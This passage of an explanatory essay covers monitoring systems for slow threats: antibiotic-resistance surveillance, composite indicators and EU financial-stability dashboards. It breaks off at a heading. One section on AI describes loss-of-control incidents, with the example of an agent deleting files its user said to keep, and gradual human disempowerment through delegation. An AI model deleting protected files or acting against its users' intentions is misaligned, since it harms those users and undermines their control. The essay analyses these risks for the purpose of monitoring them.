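# Monitoring and Indicator Systems for Slow, Dispersed Threats, from Antibiotic Resistance to AI Delegation

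## Slow, scattered threats and the parts of a monitoring system

A monitoring system measures the same quantities repeatedly so that people learn of a danger early enough to reduce it. Most such systems are designed to detect events with a place and a date, such as a flood or an outbreak of food poisoning. A smaller group tracks slow, dispersed threats, which grow gradually across many places or sectors with no single event that reveals them. Examples include bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill, tracked by antibiotic-resistance surveillance; the build-up of debt across a banking system, tracked by financial-stability dashboards; and the pressure of farming and industry on the climate and the oceans, tracked by planetary-boundaries accounting. Some AI researchers now argue that the spread of AI through the economy, culture and the state is a threat of the same general kind.

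### How a doubling goes unseen

Suppose a country has ten regional health agencies, and in an ordinary year each records about 3 cases of a rare infection that resists treatment. The numbers vary by chance, so an agency notifies the health ministry only when it records 8 or more cases in a year. Over five years the infection becomes twice as common everywhere, and each agency now records 6 cases a year. No region has reached 8, so no agency notifies the ministry, even though the national total has risen from 30 to 60.

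None of the ten agencies has made a mistake. If cases arise independently of one another, a region with a true average of 3 will record 6 or more about one year in twelve by chance, so a 6 is weak evidence of a real increase. A country with a true average of 30 will record 60 or more by chance only about once in a million years. Adding the regional counts together partly cancels the chance fluctuations but not a shared trend. With n regions of equal size, the trend in the total is n times the trend in one region, but the random scatter is only √n times as large. The trend therefore stands out √n times more clearly, or about 3.2 times for ten regions. Here, the rise is 3 cases against a typical scatter of 1.7 in one region, and 30 against 5.5 nationally.

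All of this depends on somebody doing the addition, and on the ten agencies counting the same thing.

### Creeping crises

Crisis researchers call threats of this kind "creeping crises". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with smaller precursor events along the way, while attention varies and the authorities do too little. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and climate change. It contrasts these with fast-burning crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which have a clear beginning and end. In their account, the threat and the attention people pay to it can develop quite separately, partly because a problem that policymakers do not measure may go undetected for a long time. Another reason is that often no one is responsible for it. *Understanding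 the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) points out that risk managers look after agreed, known risks and crisis managers take over once a risk has materialised, but a creeping crisis fits neither category. The definition is still in use, and *Creeping crises in the Baltic Sea Region* (Ekengren, 2026) applies it to threats to energy grids, subsea cables and medicine supplies.

The term "creeping crisis" is loose, though. In *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues object that almost every crisis counts as "creeping" once researchers apply the definition to cases, and that the definition lumps together threats that arrive unnoticed and threats that everyone can see. The second objection matters for monitoring, because better measurement can help with a threat that nobody has noticed but will probably do much less where the figures already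 exist and nobody acts on them. Boin and colleagues accept that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it because too many people depend on whatever produces it. Cheap antibiotics are one of their examples.

### Six working parts

Catching the doubling in the invented country would take six steps, in order: choose a quantity, collect data on it, make the data comparable, combine them, set a threshold, and pass a warning to someone able to act. Published guidance covers different parts of this sequence. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre, sets out ten steps that begin with a theoretical framework and end with the presentation of results. The United Nations disaster-risk office's definition of an early warning system extends to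 preparedness and timely action.

The first part of a monitoring system is an indicator, a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they think it tracks something they cannot observe directly. The handbook advises defining that target before looking at the available data, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Often no one measures the target, so the builders use a proxy indicator, which is only indirectly linked to it. The handbook's teaching example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, uses patents granted per head as a proxy for how much a country innovates. Patents are easy to count, but firms can patent more without inventing more, so the proxy can change when its target has not.

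A bad choice of indicator harms policy as well as statistics. In discussing measures of economic and social progress, the OECD's *Beyond GDP* argues that governments that measure the wrong thing will do the wrong thing, and that they will neglect problems they do not measure, as if those problems did not exist.

The next part is collection, where the main concern is surveillance coverage, meaning how much of the relevant population or activity the system observes. Suppose only four of the ten agencies send in their counts. The ministry sees a rise from 12 to 24, which chance would produce about one year in 700, so it still has good reason to investigate. But if the infection has spread only in the other six regions, the ministry's counts stay flat, just as they would if it had not spread at all. Whether the observed share resembles the rest therefore matters more than its size. Statisticians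 can fill gaps with estimates, and the handbook calls for a measure of reliability for each one. But the estimates usually come from patterns in the places already observed, which makes them poorly suited to a system meant to catch surprises.

Comparability has two layers. The first is method. When laboratories in different states fingerprint food-poisoning bacteria by the same procedure, investigators can recognise scattered cases as one outbreak; when each laboratory uses its own procedure, they mostly cannot. The second is scale. Debt as a percentage of income and house prices in euros do not add up to anything until someone converts them to a common range, a step that statisticians call normalisation. One simple method is

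I = (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

which turns every reading x into a score I between 0 and 1. Extreme values can distort it badly. If debt ratios in a group of countries run from 50 to 150 percent, a country at 100 percent scores 0.5. Add one freak country at 550 percent and the same country scores 0.1, although nothing about it has changed.

Combining the data is trivial when every agency counts the same infection, since the ministry simply adds. It becomes contentious when the indicators measure different things. One option is a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side without merging them into one number. The other is a composite index, one number calculated from several indicators by stated rules of scaling and weighting, most simply

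index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1. With three equally weighted risk indicators at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.4. Three indicators all at 0.4 give the same result, though the first case may contain an emergency and the second does not.

The handbook describes two camps on this question and does not take a side. Supporters of a single number say that it can capture something real and that it wins the attention of the press and policymakers, which matters in a creeping crisis. Opponents say that the weights are arbitrary. IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), a note from the International Panel on Social Progress, largely supports the opponents when a dashboard has no theory of the objective behind it, because the weights then come from convention or convenience. Its example is the Human Development Index, which weights its components equally because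 nobody has a reason for unequal weights. Gross domestic product (GDP) also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by their prices, and economic theory gives a reason for doing so. Most slow threats have nothing comparable to a price. A dashboard avoids false precision but leaves each reader to weigh the indicators privately.

A threshold is the value of an indicator at which its users read it as a warning or a breach. Any threshold produces both false alarms, which are warnings not followed by the event they warned of, and misses. For a given indicator, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In the invented country, a regional threshold of 8 gives each agency a false alarm only about one year in 84, but after a true doubling an agency reaches it in only about one year in four. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises the detection rate to a little over half,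 but the ministry then receives nearly one false alarm a year from the ten regions when nothing is wrong, and officials may well stop reading them. A threshold of 45 on the national total produces far fewer errors of both kinds. It gives a false alarm about once in 160 years and misses a true doubling about one year in fifty.

These figures overstate how well the method works in practice, because the example treats the normal level and the size of the chance fluctuations as known, while real systems have to estimate both. Financial supervisors can at least test their thresholds against past crises, but the scientists who set planetary boundaries have no past collapse of the whole system to test theirs against.

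The last part is the warning. *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), calls for an official source to issue authoritative, timely, accurate and "actionable" warnings, along with information on how likely the hazard is. A ministry that sees the total reach 60 still needs the authority and money to act, and the ownership problem that Boin and colleagues describe arises at this stage.

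### Incidents and gradual transfer in AI

Discussions of AI monitoring often conflate two things that need different instruments. One is the loss-of-control incident, a single case in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people using or running it. A small example is a software agent that deletes files its user told it to keep. Such an incident has a date, a system and usually a victim, so in principle people can report and count it.

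The other is delegation, which means handing a decision, or a step in making it, to an AI system. A bank lets a model approve small loans, and a ministry uses one to sort benefit claims. Each system may work as its owners asked, so an incident register would record nothing. The concern is the combined effect of many such decisions, and each institution sees only its own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this concern. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well at present, but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. People steer these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and a state that depends on its citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers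 has to keep them reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Losses in one system then spread to the others, as when companies turn economic power into political power. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe. Competition is enough to cause this without any AI system plotting it, since firms and states that keep close human oversight may lose ground to those that give it up.

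This argument is about incentives, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. The nearest historical parallel in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to grow more independent of its citizens. That parallel supports the link between dependence and influence, but it does not show that AI will remove the dependence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their account, meaningful human agency must also erode, and people must then lose any realistic way to restore it.

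If they are right, a count of delegated decisions would be a poor indicator by itself. Monitors would also need to know whether each decision is still reversible, meaning that it could in practice be returned to people. A bank that still employs loan officers could do this more easily than one that dismissed them five years ago, even if a model approves the same share of loans at both.

Existing statistics may be of limited help. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of disempowerment in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Output would grow, public services might improve, and most current government figures would look healthy. They therefore call for new metrics, including AI's share of GDP.

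## How antibiotic-resistance surveillance collects comparable data

The ten agencies in the invented country all counted the same infection in the same way. Health services in more than a hundred real countries have spent about a decade working towards this for antibiotic resistance. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) that resistant bacteria directly killed 1.14 million people in 2021. Since 2015 it has run the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), which gathers test results from national health systems in a common format.

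### From one patient to the global figures

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a high fever because *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has entered her blood. Her infection appears in the statistics only if a doctor takes a blood sample, and some doctors may prescribe an antibiotic without taking one. GLASS relies mainly on samples that doctors take during ordinary care, and their sampling habits differ between hospitals, so this first step in collecting the data is the least standardised.

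A laboratory next tries to grow bacteria from the sample and identify the species. If the patient had already taken an antibiotic, nothing may grow, even though she is still ill. If something does grow, the laboratory tests which drugs stop it. In one common method, a technician spreads the bacteria over a plate, lays small paper discs of antibiotic on top and, the next day, measures the clear ring around each disc where no bacteria grew. International standards fix the growth medium, the density of the bacteria, the temperature and the ring width at which a result changes from "susceptible" to "resistant". Two committees, one European and one American, publish these cut-offs, which differ for some drugs, so some strains count as resistant under one set but not the other.

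From this point on, surveillance uses the category instead of the measurement. This makes results easier to compare but discards information that matters for a slow threat, because a species can become a little harder to kill every year while every test result is still "susceptible".

A national centre then collects the results. A reference laboratory checks the other laboratories, for example by sending them bacteria whose resistance it already knows. The centre removes repeat tests, so a patient sampled every week counts only once a year for each species and type of infection, and the course of the illness is lost. GLASS receives the results sorted by infection type, species and antibiotic, with the patient's age and sex and whether they caught the infection in hospital, where recorded.

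Countries often don't collect comparable data on antibiotic resistance. In its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025*, WHO scored the completeness of each country's data, including patient details, the number of tests and how well they represented the country. The overall score was 53.8 percent. Only 48 of the 104 reporting countries reported having all the core components WHO recommends, which include quality checks on laboratories and adherence to international testing standards. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 1.3 percent of clinical laboratories are set up to test for bacteria, and 18 percent of those have automated equipment for testing resistance, or about one in 430 of all clinical laboratories.

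There is little sign of rapid improvement since then. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), which summarises a survey of 183 governments, reports that 36 percent of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped for the chosen bacteria and fungi, against a 2030 target of 80 percent. Governments assess themselves, so the true share may be lower.

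### What GLASS found

The 2025 report draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections from 2016 to 2023. Only 25 countries reported data for 2016, but 104 did for 2023, and those 104 hold over 70 percent of the world's population. WHO estimated resistance for 93 combinations of infection type, bacterial species and antibiotic. For example, 44.8 percent of *E. coli* bloodstream infections were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a standard first treatment.

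Newspapers reported that about one in six confirmed infections was resistant in 2023. That figure corresponds to the median of the 93 percentages, 17.2 percent, which gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. The middle half of the combinations ranged from 3.5 to 39.5 percent. Even within gonorrhoea, resistance was 0.3 percent for one drug and 75 percent for another, so the median is almost no help to a doctor choosing a drug. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* points out that the figure is also a share of tested infections, not a rate per head of population. A country's figure would not change if it halved its infections through cleaner hospitals and the same proportion stayed resistant.

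WHO's regional results for 2023 show how unevenly countries take part:

| WHO region | Member states reporting | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 30.0% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 19.6% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 14.7% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 10.2% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 9.1% |

Participation is a weak measure of surveillance coverage, though. A country counts as reporting whether it sends results from one hospital or five hundred, so South-East Asia's nearly full participation doesn't show how many patients its countries tested.

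WHO reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in 40 percent of the combinations it followed, by 5 to 15 percent a year. It followed only 16 combinations over time, compared with 93 for 2023 alone. Its chart reduces the 16 to ten pairs of species and drug, of which four show a clear rise. Three of those four involve carbapenems, which doctors are supposed to keep for severe infections. In *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of hospital infections, resistance to the carbapenem imipenem grew by 15.3 percent a year. These are relative increases, so this one compounds to a doubling over five years, the same size of change that went unseen in the invented country.

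Other trends are too uncertain to classify as rising or falling. For ciprofloxacin resistance in *Shigella*, which causes severe diarrhoea, the central estimate was a rise of 27.2 percent a year, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.1 percent to a rise of 66.1 percent. WHO describes this resistance as stable, but the range seems too wide to support that description.

### Countries that test less report more resistance

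WHO compared 95 countries and found that those testing fewer bloodstream infections per million people reported more resistance in them. The correlation was r = –0.74, where –1 is a perfect inverse straight-line relation and 0 is no straight-line relation. This pattern is the data set's central weakness because it has two quite different explanations.

Resistance may really be higher where testing is scarce. Countries with few laboratories also tend to have weak infection control, and their doctors prescribe without knowing which drug will work. In the same 95 countries, resistance was higher where access to basic health services was poorer (r = –0.77), and this correlation was about as strong as the one with low testing. Alternatively, countries that test little may also test selectively. If only large referral hospitals have a laboratory, and their doctors send samples mainly from patients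 who are not getting better, the tested infections will be the worst ones.

Selection of this kind can produce very large errors. Suppose 1,000 people have an infection and 200 of them, or 20 percent, have a resistant strain. Everyone receives the standard antibiotic, and doctors take a sample only when it fails. It fails in 80 percent of the resistant cases, which is 160 people, and in 10 percent of the other 800, which is 80 people. The laboratory therefore receives 240 samples, finds that 160 are resistant and reports 67 percent. In general,

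measured share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the true resistant share, a is the chance that a resistant infection gets a test, and b is the same chance for a susceptible one.

The reported share depends on a and b only through their ratio. Testing ten million infections under the same rule would still give 67 percent, so the 23 million infections in GLASS do not by themselves prevent this bias. If a and b are equal, the formula returns the true share, apart from chance variation, however few people the laboratory tests. Suppose the hospitals also begin to sample half of the patients who recover normally. This adds 20 resistant and 360 susceptible infections, and the reported figure drops to 180 out of 620, or 29 percent, even though the bacteria have not changed. A group of countries that sampled different shares of these patients would show a strong negative correlation between testing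 and reported resistance, even if they all had the same true level.

Good evidence shows that hospitals test in this way. *The prevalence and clinical context of antimicrobial resistance amongst medical inpatients* reports that 98 percent of patients at a referral hospital in Rwanda had already received antibiotics, for a median of three days, before anyone took the sample. Infections that the drugs could cure had often cleared by then, or would no longer grow in the laboratory. A lack of laboratories does not fully explain the habit. In a study by Huang and colleagues of 534,374 emergency visits to a large Chinese hospital, described in the 2026 editorial *Improved diagnostic microbiology for efficient AMR surveillance*, doctors took a bacterial culture before treatment in fewer than 1 percent of the visits that ended in antibiotics. The rate differed considerably between the two campuses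 and between medical and surgical teams, which suggests that working routines were the main cause.

Testing rates also affect the published resistance percentages. *Selection and co-selection of antibiotic resistances among Escherichia coli by antibiotic use* compared primary care samples across areas and found artificially high resistance in areas with low testing rates.

The high figures from poorer countries may still reflect a real problem. *Laboratory-based versus population-based surveillance of antimicrobial resistance to inform empirical treatment* compared routine laboratory results for urinary infections in Indonesia with a survey that included every patient who met a fixed definition. It reports that the two methods gave different results, especially for outpatients, and concludes that laboratory data are a poor guide to first treatment. But both methods found strikingly high resistance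 to most of the antibiotics. Selective testing therefore distorted a real problem in this case, and the same is probably true of many countries in GLASS, although nobody can yet say how much of the reported resistance is real and how much comes from selective testing.

Inflated resistance figures may also make resistance worse. WHO notes that doctors often give carbapenems as a precaution where they cannot test. An inflated figure is one more reason to do so, and heavy use of these drugs is a main driver of resistance to them. Counts of AI incidents have a similar weakness, since they also start with cases that somebody chose to report.

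### What the statistical correction can repair

WHO calculates its estimates from the raw percentages using a Bayesian statistical model. The model adjusts for patients' age and sex and for surveillance coverage, and gives a range of plausible values for each estimate.

The adjustment for age is the easier one to defend. Suppose resistance is 30 percent in older patients and 10 percent in younger ones, and each group has half of all infections. If 80 percent of the tested patients are older, the raw figure is 26 percent. Weighting the two groups equally, to match their shares of infections, corrects it to 20 percent. This works because statisticians know, at least roughly, the age distribution of a country's population.

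Differences in testing coverage are harder to adjust for, because nobody knows what untested patients' results would have been. Gwen Knight, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, explains the method in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*. The model uses the data to estimate how resistance changes with the number of reported infections per head, then predicts what a country's resistance level would be if its coverage were higher. Knight thinks this only "somewhat" captures the bias.

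The model relies on a relation between coverage and resistance that mixes the effects of selective sampling and poor infection control. Imagine that a country with little testing reports 60 percent resistance and a country with a lot of testing reports 20 percent. Lowering the first figure is right if selective sampling causes the whole gap, but it would hide an emergency if poor infection control is the cause. The data provide no clear way to distinguish these cases. Coverage also measures only how many infections a country reports, not how doctors chose which patients to test, so the model would treat a country that tests every tenth patient the same as one that tests only treatment failures if both reported equal numbers. The published uncertainty ranges assume that the model is right, so they do not include this error. Large parts of Central Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa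 send little or no data, which leaves the model hardly anything to correct.

Knight has more confidence in the trends than in the levels. As testing spreads, it should bring in milder cases and lower the reported percentage. If the percentage rises anyway, resistance itself has probably risen. In the example above, if true resistance grew from 20 to 30 percent while the hospitals widened their testing as before, the reported figure would still fall from 67 to 41 percent. An increase that shows up despite wider testing must therefore be fairly strong. Testing did spread between 2016 and 2023, when the number of bloodstream infections reported per million people grew by a median of 20 percent a year.

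Knight's argument depends on the extra tests reaching ordinary patients. If they came mostly from more referral hospitals, the tested patients would be no more representative than before. She makes an exception for cases where laboratories pay special attention to one resistant strain. For *Klebsiella*, though, the GLASS results provide a partial check that she does not mention. Resistance to imipenem, a carbapenem, rose by 15.3 percent a year, while resistance to cefotaxime, a cephalosporin, stayed flat over the same years. A shift towards sicker patients would probably have raised both, so the carbapenem trend is one of the more believable findings in the GLASS report, and considerably more believable than any ranking of countries by resistance level.

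### Animals, food and water

Resistant bacteria also move between people, farm animals, food and sewage, and other organisations are responsible for measuring them outside people. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) runs InFARM, which collects data on resistance in animals and food and has users in over 50 countries. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) runs ANIMUSE, a database on the quantities of antimicrobials given to animals. By 2025, 157 countries had contributed reports, which covered 71 percent of the world's farm animals by weight. Reported use fell 5 percent between 2020 and 2022. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a partner of these organisations, appears to have no comparable data collection. In its draft plan, WHO describes environmental monitoring as limited and asks countries to set it up.

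These systems do not yet provide a joint picture across sectors. GLASS measures the share of infections that resist a drug, mostly in people ill enough for a doctor to send a sample, while ANIMUSE measures how much of a drug farmers and vets use. One measure could fall while the other rises and both could be accurate, and there is no way to convert between them. The four organisations are developing a Global Integrated Surveillance System to hold data from all sectors. Storing the data together will make comparisons easier to attempt, but blood samples from hospitals and swabs from chickens will still not be comparable.

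WHO's Tricycle protocol, published in 2021, instead measures a single indicator everywhere, *E. coli* that produces extended-spectrum beta-lactamases. These enzymes break down many common antibiotics, including the third-generation cephalosporins. Laboratories use closely matched methods to look for these bacteria in hospital patients and healthy pregnant women, in chickens from markets, and in rivers and wastewater. The pregnant women come to clinics for routine checks, not because a treatment failed, so sampling them avoids much of the selection bias that affects GLASS data.

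A single indicator gives a narrow view of resistance. According to GLASS, *E. coli* resistance to third-generation cephalosporins was roughly stable worldwide between 2018 and 2023, and the clear increases were in resistance to carbapenems. A monitoring system that tracked only cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli* would probably have missed them.

### The Fleming Fund

Selective testing ends only when more hospitals can test, and in many poorer countries foreign aid paid for the laboratories. Britain's largest aid programme of this kind, the Fleming Fund, began in 2015 with £265 million and had spent £475 million in more than 20 countries by the time it ended. It helped countries produce and share data and supported 170 national action plans. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes the fund as a leading international funder of resistance surveillance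 in Africa and Asia.

The British government closed the Fleming Fund because of a wider cut in foreign aid. In a written answer to Parliament, *Fleming Fund*, the health minister Merron (2025) said that Britain was reducing its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for security and defence, and that the fund would therefore end with its existing grants by March 2026. She did not cite any finding that the programme had failed.

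A later evaluation by the consultancy Itad (2026) was favourable overall. It compared 22 countries the fund had supported with a matched group of other countries eligible for aid, measured how much each group changed on 15 topics between 2019 and 2024, and attributed the difference to the fund. Human health surveillance improved by 0.11 more on a standardised scale in the supported countries, which were also about 25 percent more likely to use animal health data in administrative decisions. Better results were more closely associated with longer support than with more money. Food surveillance and progress on national plans hardly changed, and routine data analysis and sharing between sectors lagged behind the laboratories.

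Itad calls the effect "transformative", which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers. If the scale counts standard deviations, as such scales usually do, 0.11 is a small difference for a programme of this size. The data come from questionnaires in which governments rate themselves, and a government that receives money for surveillance has some reason to report progress. The department that paid for the fund also paid for the evaluation. The results are still some evidence that the money helped, since the comparison group filled in the same questionnaires.

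It is too early for the closure to show up in GLASS data. In November 2026 WHO was still quoting the one-in-six figure for 2023, and it does not seem to have published newer global estimates this year. If testing in the former recipient countries shrinks back to a few referral hospitals, the next estimates could show higher resistance there even if real resistance has not risen, because testing would be more selective.

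Other sources of money look uncertain, a weakness that monitoring systems in other fields share. Ministers are due to meet in Abuja, Nigeria, on 6–8 December 2026 to discuss a draft compact on resistance. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that the draft calls on governments to strengthen surveillance and report routinely to WHO, FAO and WOAH. According to the draft, only about 10 percent of national action plans have adequate funding. The UN bodies that would receive the data also face budget cuts.

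### The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action

Unlike climate policy, antibiotic resistance still has no standing scientific panel that assesses the evidence for governments. An inter-agency group recommended one to the UN Secretary-General in 2019. *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, a page by the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR (the joint office of WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH), says the panel is needed because data on resistance are often split between sectors, which makes it hard for policymakers to judge and rank possible measures.

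The UN General Assembly invited the four organisations in September 2024 to establish the panel during 2025. They planned to launch it on 10 December, according to South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), but missed that date. Part of the difficulty was legal. Cars, Manaley and colleagues, who include researchers and heads of several health organisations, observe that the General Assembly's invitation left the question of authority open, and that the four bodies had to find a valid way to create the panel under their own rules. Governments also had to agree on who would control it. Global Strategy Lab (2025), a research centre in Toronto, reviewed an early draft that gave the decisions to a committee of 30 independent experts in human, animal, plant and environmental health, and involved governments less directly than the previous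 version.

WHO's draft plan of May 2026 prematurely lists the panel among existing bodies. In September, *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (Poirier, 2026) still called the panel "forthcoming" and treated its funding and independence as unsettled. The latest account, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (November 2026), says that the founding documents are ready and that the four organisations will establish the panel later in 2026.

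Cars and colleagues want the panel to publish a global assessment every two years, annual reports on coming risks, and quick notes on questions that governments raise. They don't want it to do primary research, so it would depend on the same hospital samples as everyone else, but it could tell ministers how far to trust a figure such as one in six.

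## How financial-stability dashboards combine indicators and test warnings

Health ministries do not yet have a standing panel to tell them how far they can trust their figures, but Europe's financial authorities have had a comparable body since January 2011. The 2008 crisis showed that nobody was responsible for financial risks across the whole EU, so governments set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which brings together 78 institutions, mostly central banks and supervisors. The ESRB has better data to start with than WHO does, because markets produce prices every day and supervisors can order banks to report. It has more difficulty combining dozens of series that measure different things and deciding which readings justify a warning.

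### The ESRB dashboard

EU law requires the ESRB to maintain a dashboard of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads widely enough through the financial system to harm the whole economy. The June 2025 edition has 71 numbered indicators in eight groups, ranging from household debt and house prices to the reserves of clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades. None of the indicators measures how much banks rely on AI.

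The ESRB (2025) describes its dashboard on the front page as "not an early-warning system" and tells users not to draw mechanical conclusions from it. This caution is justified because a statistical early-warning system needs a threshold for each indicator and a record of how often readings above that threshold came before a crisis. The dashboard has no such record and almost no thresholds apart from legal limits, such as the EU's ceiling on government deficits.

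Many of the indicators are also ambiguous. The ESRB's guide to them (2026) explains that fast lending growth may mean banks are lending to people who cannot repay, while slow growth may mean banks are too weak to support the economy. Low lending margins can encourage excessive borrowing, and high ones can cut small firms off from credit. Somebody who knows the country has to decide which interpretation fits.

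The ESRB chooses indicators that are relevant to policy, have data available and, where possible, are forward-looking. Selecting for available data departs from the OECD handbook's advice to define what to measure before looking at the data, and probably favours long-established parts of the financial system over new ones.

The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by three senior officials and an academic, recommends linking the dashboard to the ESRB's warnings openly enough that outsiders could tell from a change in the indicators whether a warning would follow. At present, ESRB staff start from last quarter's risk assessment and ask whether anything material has changed. That routine suits sudden shocks better than slow threats, because a risk that grows a little every quarter may never count as a material change, even if it doubles over a few years.

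### Fifteen measures in one number

The first chart on the dashboard is itself a composite index, the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS). Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012), in *CISS*, designed it to measure how much strain the euro area's financial system is under now. It uses 15 measures, three from each of five parts of the system:

| Part of the system | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
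| Money market | 19% | Swings in the three-month interbank rate; the gap between that rate and the yield on French treasury bills; banks' use of the central banks' overnight lending facility |
| Bond market | 22% | Swings in German government bonds; the extra yield on company bonds; the gap between swap rates and government yields |
| Share market | 14% | Swings in share prices; the largest loss over two years; how far shares and government bonds move in opposite directions |
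| Banks and other financial firms | 25% | Swings in bank shares beyond those of the market; the extra yield on financial firms' bonds; large share losses combined with low valuations |
| Foreign exchange | 20% | Swings in the euro against the dollar, the yen and the pound |

The first step puts all 15 measures on one scale by ranking each new reading against that measure's own past. A reading that ranks r among n readings, counted from the lowest, scores r/n, so one that ranks 900th out of 1,000 scores 0.9. Ranking avoids the distortion that one extreme value causes under simple lowest-to-highest scaling, because that value takes up only one place in the order. But ranking loses information at the top, where a reading slightly above the old record and one ten times the old record both score 1.

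Since 2002 the calculation has ranked each week's reading only against data up to that week. If the index used later data, a crisis week's reading could be revised until it looked ordinary, which would make any fixed threshold useless. Holló and colleagues found that their real-time series differed from one calculated with the full data by only 0.015 on average and 0.076 at most.

The second step averages the three scores in each part of the system, which gives five sub-indices. The third combines the five with a formula from portfolio theory, the method investors use to work out the risk of a collection of shares:

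CISS = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ sᵢ sⱼ ρᵢⱼ

Here s is a sub-index, w is its weight, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between sub-indices i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same. The double sum runs over all 25 pairs. The CISS is lower when markets come under stress at different times, just as an investor's risk is lower when shares fall on different days.

Correlation between the sub-indices has a large effect on the index. Suppose all five sub-indices stand at 0.8 and have equal weights of 0.2. Each pair then contributes 0.16 × 0.16 × ρ, or 0.0256ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With perfect correlation, all 25 pairs count in full and the index is 0.64. With no correlation, only the five pairs of a sub-index with itself count, and the index is 0.128. An ordinary average would be 0.8 in both cases.

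The correlations change from week to week. Each week, the calculation multiplies two sub-indices' deviations from their midpoint of 0.5, then mixes 7 percent of this product with 93 percent of the previous estimate. A week's influence therefore halves after about ten weeks. Two markets count as positively correlated when both are unusually tense or both are unusually calm.

In the earlier example, three indicators at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 had the same average as three at 0.4. If the readings stayed at those levels long enough for the correlations to settle, the CISS formula would give 0.04 for the first set and 0.16 for the second. A lasting emergency in one market would therefore score a quarter as much as mild readings everywhere. That is defensible for an index of system-wide stress, but it would be a poor way to look for a serious problem in a single sector.

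The weights in the CISS have a better justification than those of most composite indices. Holló and colleagues estimated how much industrial production fell when each sub-index rose, and averaged eight such estimates. Other weights made little difference to the result. They also found a threshold level of the CISS above which production collapsed and below which a rise in stress had no statistically significant effect on it. They concede that building such an index involves "many arbitrary and subjective choices", and that crises are too rare to show which choices were right.

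### Present stress and slow build-up

The CISS did not rise before the largest crisis in its history. Danielsson (2017), in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, reports that its lowest readings came in the five years before the crisis and that it stood at 0.08 in June 2007, as the crisis was starting. It reached 0.71 in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and 0.84 that December, after the worst was over.

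This criticism is right about the CISS as a warning device, but its designers meant it to measure risk that has already materialised. Market prices are a poor guide to the slow build-up of risk because lenders charge little for risk in a boom. The optimism that feeds the boom therefore also keeps the index low.

Danielsson's complaint about precision is harder to dismiss. The index rose from 0.18 to 0.32 around Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU, and the ECB gave no margin of error to show whether the change was meaningful. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) partly addresses this problem. It presents a daily version of the index and a statistical test of how high the index must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the paper's US data, every recession coincided with high stress, but high stress also occurred without a recession. The new version forecast severe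 drops in growth better than other financial indicators, but only over short periods.

Slow build-up needs a different kind of indicator. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared many candidates for guiding when banks should add to their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt has risen above its usual path, performed best. The study favours other indicators for deciding when to let banks use that capital, such as the extra yield on risky bonds, because they move once trouble has begun. The ESRB dashboard contains both kinds of indicator, which is another reason a reader cannot simply count how many are high.

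### The credit-to-GDP gap

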